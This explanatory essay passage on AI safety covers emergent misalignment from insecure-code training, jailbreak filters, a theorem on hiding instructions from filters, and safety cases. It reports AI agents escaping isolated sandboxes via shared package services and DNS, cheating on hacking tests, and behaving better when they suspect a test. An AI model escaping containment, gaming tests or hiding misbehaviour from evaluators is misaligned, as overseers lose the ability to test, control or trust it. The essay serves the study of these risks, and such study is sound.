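| Further training | Hostile or harmful answers to the selected questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | About 20% |
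| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, with a good reason | Almost none |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | Almost none |

The third version learned from the same flawed code but differed in whether the assistant seemed to be deceiving the user, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The fourth version shows that the effect isn't simply a loss of the model's training to refuse. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, so a tester who checked only refusals could easily have concluded that it was safe.

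The amount and type of training data mattered too. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that training on 500 different examples had little effect. The researchers also got hostile answers by training a model on lists of numbers, some with bad associations, such as 666. GPT-4.1, a newer model, was affected more than GPT-4o. The smaller GPT-4o mini was not affected unless the researchers asked it for code. When they trained a model to write insecure code only after a planted trigger, its hostile answers also appeared only after the trigger.

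Some evidence suggests that experts had not expected this. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mentions of Hitler. The survey was informal, and it asked researchers to rate their surprise rather than make predictions. But Betley also told Quanta Magazine that his group had found the effect by accident.

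Except in the version with a trigger, the hostile answers were frequent enough that ordinary testing would have found them quickly. If 5.9 percent of answers are hostile, a tester who asks 50 independent questions has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. But nobody who had just trained a model to write code had a reason to ask it about its wishes or its views on humans.

### Why did the lesson spread?

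Evans suggested that each training example makes the model slightly more malicious, because a malicious assistant would often hide a flaw in someone's code and a well-meaning one hardly ever would. The model would only need to be malicious when writing code to fit these examples. But none of them shows the assistant behaving well elsewhere, so nothing in the training limits the change to code.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could explain why the results were so different in the version where users asked for insecure code. Suppose a malicious assistant hides a flaw in half of its programs and a well-meaning one does so in 5 percent. Seeing one flawed program should multiply the odds that the assistant is malicious by ten, and seeing three by the same assistant should multiply them by 1,000. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds would stay the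 same. This is only an analogy, because training doesn't calculate odds this way.

According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), other researchers argue that broad misalignment is also easier for a model to learn than misbehaviour confined to one task. It fits the training examples better, is more stable, and is more common in the text the model first learned from. That text includes many stories about villains but probably few about people who behave badly only when they write software.

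OpenAI researchers found signs of such a character inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, which people can often interpret.

1. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training and picked out 1,000 that had become more active.
2. They strengthened each one artificially in the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused bad answers, and weakened it in the misaligned models to see whether it prevented them.
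3. They examined the ten features with the strongest effects.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" found that training a model on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance could make it misaligned more broadly, and so could rewarding it only for wrong answers. The paper traced this misalignment to features inside the models. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which was active in every misaligned model examined. Some of the models that reason in writing mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

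Later experiments also support this account. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small set of character-related patterns during training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding the same patterns to a model without the harmful training raised its rate to as much as 45.4 percent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

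But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character, reporting that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. They found no single direction in the activations that worked across differently trained models, and they think the effect is predictable from the training data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, consider the question open because each explanation rests on different models, data and training methods.

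Even the size of the effect is uncertain. Domingues and colleagues point out that the measured rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for counting an answer as bad. Betley's group, for example, reported rates of 20 percent and 5.9 percent for the same model on different sets of questions. Domingues and colleagues also measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, in eight models and with 13 sets of training data, and found that models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways.

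*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested whether leading AI models could predict such a problem beforehand from the training data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0 percent, while random guessing would score 50 percent. A more structured method, which also used results from weaker models, reached 69.7 percent. Li and colleagues therefore seem partly right that the effect is predictable, but a developer would still have to test the trained model.

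Wang and colleagues found less misalignment in more realistic conditions. When they trained models on answers that people had written, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

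Further training on only about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment in the insecure-code model. Yudkowsky's argument depends on corrections affecting only the cases they address. These corrections spread much further, which is evidence against applying his argument too widely. But Domingues and colleagues cite research in which some remedies only hid the misalignment. The treated models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues.

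### Filters against dangerous requests

Training alone doesn't make a model reliable, so companies also add filters. A filter is usually a second AI model that checks requests, answers or both, and blocks the dangerous ones. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a trial in which people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past a prototype, for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single approach that worked on all ten test questions. One apparent success was due to a fault just outside the filter people had concentrated on, as has happened with formally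 verified software. The surrounding system kept sending text for a short time after the filter had flagged it.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, the new filters cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and increased the computation needed by 23.7 percent.

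Attackers can make up for a success rate as low as 4.4 percent by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance, 16 attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of getting at least one answer. But real attempts aren't independent, and one answer may be of little use to someone who needs help with every step of a complicated process. Researchers therefore prefer to measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

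In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its filters. The filters held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight of the test's questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the test. It was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged for the whole week.

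*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its filters judge an answer together with the request, whereas the old ones judged them separately. It also screens every conversation with a probe on the main model's activations, using little compute. The table compares four versions, with "serious hole" meaning an attack that got useful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

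| Version | Serious holes | Attempts | Holes per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One filter for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| The final version, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

According to Anthropic, the final version refuses only 0.05 percent of harmless requests and adds about 1 percent to the computation required, both clear improvements. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding no more than one. The questions and prizes also changed between trials.

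The probe also seems a good addition because it and the separate filter tended to catch different attacks, so the two together did better than either alone.

No participant in the official trial of the final version found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote about the previous version that experts outside the prize programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A prize trial therefore tests a filter against its participants, and others may have better tools.

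The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that jailbreaking the second took experts about 40 times as much effort. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the times as 10 minutes for the first model and 7 hours for the second. The institute's testers still found weaknesses in every system they tried.

Strong protection doesn't extend to every subject or every model. According to the summary of Davies's talk, getting help with biological misuse took five hours of effort, but getting other harmful content took only 10 minutes. More capable models were not much harder to break, so the improvement seems to come from work on safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), a comparison of four leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6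 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000. But the costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold, and an attacker who can choose between models will pick the least protected one that is capable enough.

### Can a filter catch every harmful request?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones for every possible model. Their main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long calculation to solve. In the standard design, the solver repeatedly squares a number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large number *N*. Whoever made *N* by multiplying two secret primes knows a shortcut. Everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another, even with extra computers.

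In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle. People can phrase an ordinary request in many ways, so the attacker can encode the puzzle in the choice of wording while the request still looks innocent. A model that runs for long enough can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs for much less time can't distinguish the request from an ordinary one.

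The theorem has several conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.
- The filter must be much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would be just as hard to trust.
- The filter can't examine the model's weights or activations.
- The model must be one that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model is contrived.

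They also proved versions in which the filter can take much longer, but in those versions the model must cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key. Another theorem, about filters that check answers, shows that a model could produce harmful answers that even a filter that runs for longer than the model can't tell from safe ones. This result depends on a definition of harm that the filter can't apply directly, as might happen with a long business plan whose effects are hard to foresee.

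The last condition in the list most limits the theorem's practical importance. The theorem shows that some model defeats every fast filter, not that ordinary chatbots do, and it can't be used to predict how often Anthropic's filters will fail. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, including the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That is a good reason not to promise a perfect filter, but so far people have got past real filters without using time-lock puzzles.

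Ball and colleagues conclude that filters can't make a model safe if they have no access to its internals. Anthropic's probe reads the model's activations, so their theorem doesn't directly apply to it. But a probe doesn't guarantee safety either, because a dishonest developer could try to hide what the model's activations mean.

### Models that suspect a test

Most of the evidence about AI safeguards comes from tests, which are informative only if a model behaves roughly as it would elsewhere. One problem is cheating. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking abilities. That month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

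A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. The model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. But it also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic said made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment.

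Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share *s* of test cases and behaves perfectly in all of those. If it misbehaves at a rate *m* in the others, testers will see a rate of

(1 − *s*)*m*

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves 50 percent of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of tests, its developers will see misbehaviour in only 2 percent of them. If it suspects a test in just 10 percent of real conversations, it will misbehave in 45 percent of them. Running more tests of the same kind would only give the developers a more precise estimate of the 2 percent figure.

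This worst case assumes that suspicion always leads to good behaviour, but a model can mention that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 but broke out of the weakened sandbox at almost the same rate, in 3.3 percent of scenarios. Suspicion is therefore probably not the main reason for the low figure, but this is only indirect evidence, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

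A language model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to do so. The model's training text includes descriptions of AI tests, and many test scenarios look artificial. Developers can make their scenarios more realistic, but a more capable model may still detect small differences from real use.

Researchers can also interfere directly with a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more in some scenarios. The result gives a rough idea of how much the suspicion affects behaviour, provided the researchers found all the relevant activity and disturbed nothing else. Developers can avoid that uncertainty by watching how a model behaves in normal use. OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's flattery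 this way, but only after the update had reached ChatGPT's users.

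## What limits the harm from failures nobody foresaw?

Once GPT-4o's flattering update was in use, the harm depended on how many people it reached and how soon OpenAI withdrew it. Engineers can prepare for both without knowing what will go wrong. If a fault does harm at a rate *r* in each of *N* copies of a system, and runs for a time *T* before someone stops it, the total harm is

*rNT*

Whatever causes a failure, giving the system less access reduces *r*, releasing it to a few users first reduces *N*, and noticing the failure early reduces *T*. The formula leaves out harm that spreads by itself or cannot be undone, and the main dispute about very capable AI is about that kind of harm.

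### Stopping in a safe state

On most trains, air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train holds the brakes off. If a carriage breaks away, the pipe opens, the pressure drops and the brakes come on, whatever made the carriage break away. Engineers call a condition like this a safe state, meaning that the system can remain in it without doing harm.

Some systems remain dangerous after they stop. When the earthquake struck Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically, as intended. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, at first about 6 percent as much as at full power. The tsunami then cut off the electricity for cooling, and the fuel melted.

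An airliner in flight has no safe state to switch to when something fails, so designers have to keep enough of it working to reach a runway. Regulators also require twin-engined airliners to stay close enough to an airport to reach it within an hour on one engine, unless the regulator has approved a longer distance. The rule helps no matter why an engine stops, even if nobody foresaw the cause.

For an AI model in a laboratory, the obvious safe state is to produce no output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts research models within 35 seconds of a decision to stop them. The models also halt if this system fails.

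If a person has to decide whether to stop a system, it can keep running long after a monitor detects a failure. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops such jobs automatically when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

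Stopping also gets riskier as people give AI more to do. An agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors with only half of them.

### Limiting where a system works and what it can reach

Developers can keep a system out of situations it may not handle. Driverless-car companies limit the roads, speeds and weather in which their cars may operate, so they don't have to prepare for other conditions. This works only if someone notices when conditions change. In the November storm, for example, at least two Waymo cars still got stuck on flooded streets. Companies also have a financial incentive to widen these limits.

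The equivalent inside a computer is to give each program only the access it needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle, least privilege, in 1975. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed whole machines because the program that read it ran in the Windows kernel. With less access, the program might have crashed without taking down the rest of the machine.

In 2018, Simon Biggs, Damon Lee and Gernot Heiser examined critical vulnerabilities in Linux, where much of the system runs with full access. They estimated that 96 percent would no longer have been critical in a system with a very small kernel, because the faulty part could have done less damage. The estimate may be optimistic, since they made it on paper and Heiser helped lead the seL4 project, which makes such a kernel. But even a considerably lower figure would still be large.

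Restrictions on separate parts of a system can fail where the parts share something. In the July 2026 test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from the internet and from each other. But the agents could write files to an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it first to exchange messages and then to reach the internet. The agent that escaped in September used DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Designers can easily overlook supporting services like these when they list the ways an agent could get out.

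### Releasing in stages

A company that releases an update to 1 percent of its customers can find a fault before it reaches the other 99 percent. The chance that the fault doesn't appear in the first group follows the same formula as the chance that tests miss it, with machines in place of tests. One percent of the machines that CrowdStrike's update crashed is 85,000. A group that size would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one machine in 10,000, but would have less than a 1 percent chance of revealing one that affects one in 10 million.

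The stages also have to last longer than a failure takes to appear. GPT-4o's flattery became clear only about two days after the release was complete.

Reverting to earlier software can also cause harm. In late July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on a few servers at a time, but missed one of the eight. Nothing went wrong until 1 August, when the first orders that used the new feature arrived. On the eighth server, those orders activated an obsolete routine that traded without limit. Staff responded by removing the new software from the other seven servers, where it had been working, and the obsolete routine then ran on all eight. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

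Sometimes there is no practical way to undo a release. Owners can take months to install new firmware, and a developer who publishes a model's weights can't retrieve the copies.

### Watching for anything unusual

Andres Freund found the xz backdoor because he noticed that logins were taking longer than they should, not because he was looking for a backdoor. Automatic monitors similarly compare a system's behaviour with a record of normal behaviour, and often also check for known warning signs.

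Monitoring for unusual events is difficult because most of them are harmless. Suppose a monitor checks a million AI sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000. If a person needs five minutes to dismiss each false alarm, dismissing them all takes about 83 hours a day. The company can hire about ten people to do this, or make the monitor less sensitive and miss more failures.

Staff who see too many alarms may also stop taking them seriously. Under guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, according to 卜淑情's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The pause helps when everyone ignores an alert, but not when someone acknowledges it out of habit.

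### Safety cases and their defeaters

Someone still has to decide whether these measures make a system safe enough to use. In several industries, developers justify that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

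Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through part of a case about an AI model that criminals might use for hacking. Its logic runs roughly like this:

- The claim is that releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk.
- The argument is that the model would not help people carry out known kinds of attack, and that it poses no risk of new kinds.
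- The evidence might include tests in which the model failed at hacking tasks.
- A defeater is a stated reason why the case might be wrong. For example, the model might have failed the tests on purpose.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes defeaters that rebut a claim from those that undercut it. Evidence that someone had used a model to rob a bank would rebut the claim that the model is harmless. Evidence that the model had failed tests on purpose would only undercut that claim, because the tests would no longer support it but the model might still be harmless.

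*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends actively searching for defeaters, which are reasons a safety case might be wrong, and recording the answers to them, because people who write a safety case tend to look for support for it. Like any list of scenarios, a list of defeaters leaves out whatever nobody thought of, so Barrett, Fox and colleagues want outsiders to look for flaws as well.

They also calculated how confident a developer would have to be in each part. Their fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95 percent confident in the whole, a developer would need 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3 percent, confidence in each part. A full case might have 50 parts, and 99.3 percent confidence in each would then give only about 70 percent overall. This assumes that the parts are independent and that the whole case fails if any part does. Several separate arguments for the same claim could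 raise the figure.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, was supposed to find dangers like this one.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the Ministry of Defence left the safety case entirely to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base took part, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been dealt with properly. The safety case also failed to address the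 lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel lines ran close to pipes at about 400 degrees.

The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Crews had seen fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s but had come to regard them as normal rather than as a warning.

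Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". The writers had set out to show that the aircraft was safe, a tendency that a search for defeaters is meant to correct. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but wanted them to be short and written in-house with the people who fly and repair the aircraft. The review also recommended renaming them "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*). Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry has reviewed risk cases as a method and rejected them.

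### How AI developers use them

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Under the guidelines, someone other than a case's author writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case, and the training team has to reply. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the training. If someone finds a new flaw that undermines the case, OpenAI is supposed to pause all training that relies on that case.

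The dissenting report should make another failure like Nimrod less likely. But the reviewers all work for the company whose product they may delay, so they have more to lose than an outside critic would.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company's protections change as a model moves towards release, with a safety review before each step.

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
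|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolation, with no internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | With access to the internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | The model's training, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | With many outside people and organisations | The model's training, filters and later investigation |

Access increases most at the second stage, before the public sees the model. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model, whereas an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by requiring a safety argument before training continues.

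AI could also bring back paper safety in a new form. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a rushed company can have AI write a coherent safety case that nobody there really understands. They propose that whoever approves a model should first have to explain the case, make predictions from it and challenge it.

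### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing 92 people. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

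NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976, and it removes names from the reports before sharing them. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person involved reports them within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to admit mistakes.

Flying became much safer in the following decades, but nobody can say how much of this came from the reports. After the same crash, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Counting the reports doesn't help either, because the number rises both when flying gets more dangerous and when pilots become more candid.

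Reports also prevent harm only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found records of 15,214 earlier occasions, over just more than three years, when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there, including 85 very near misses.

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require them to report within 72 hours. California's definition mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe substantially more likely.

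California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research organisation. In aviation terms, the law covers crashes but hardly any near misses. GovAI wants developers to report near misses too, including those during training and internal use, and wants independent investigations of the serious ones. It also suggests trying out legal protection, much like the FAA's waiver, for companies that report early and candidly. OpenAI supports a narrower duty to notify any organisation whose systems a model breaks into (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

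### Will there be a second attempt?

The aviation industry can learn from its failures because it survives each crash and next week's flights will be much like this week's. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether either condition holds for AI.

OpenAI has long favoured iterative deployment, in which a company releases gradually more capable models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI (2025) names this as one of the foundations of its safety framework. Supporters argue that no laboratory can imagine what millions of people will do with a model, so some failures will appear only in use, and it is better to discover them while models are weak and the damage is small. A company that kept its models private until they were very powerful would face all of those failures at once, in a society that had had no time to adapt.

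Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can study only AI that is too weak to overpower humanity, but their safety methods have to work on AI that is strong enough to do so. The first such AI will be the first real test, and if the methods fail, nobody will be left to improve them. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. An AI might also behave well only because misbehaving would not yet succeed, so its good record would be weak evidence of what it would do with more power. Gradual release doesn't remove the problem, because some model will still be the first that could overpower humanity.

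A made-up example shows how the two positions differ. A company releases five models, and only the fifth could do irreversible harm. The first has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure, and the chance halves with each model through the fourth as the company learns from earlier ones. If the fifth model's failures resemble the earlier ones, the chance halves again to about 0.6 percent, a sixteenth of what it was for the first. If its new abilities make it fail in a new way, the chance might still be 10 percent. The first four models would have the same record in both cases.

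The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The July agents broke out while the damage was still limited, outside researchers investigated, and OpenAI rebuilt its isolation, which is how learning from failure should work. In September, another agent escaped by a different route, although a monitor caught it within 15 minutes. Neither escape showed whether a model would hide its intentions until it could succeed. Models often suspect they are being tested, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss but doesn't show that any model has such a plan.

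Both escapes happened before any public release. The simplest version of iterative deployment, releasing a model to a few customers first, does not protect against what the model does in the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly observes that risks now emerge during development.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that no number of recoverable failures can prove that the first irreversible one will resemble them. But it may still resemble them, and critics can fairly ask for evidence that it won't. Iterative deployment has a good record with flattery and similar faults, which are common, visible and fairly easy to reverse.

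OpenAI no longer relies on it alone. Lehane writes that the company will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on the company's safety team, left and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. But to stop in time, a company would have to recognise beforehand which model could do irreversible harm, which again requires predicting a failure it has never seen.
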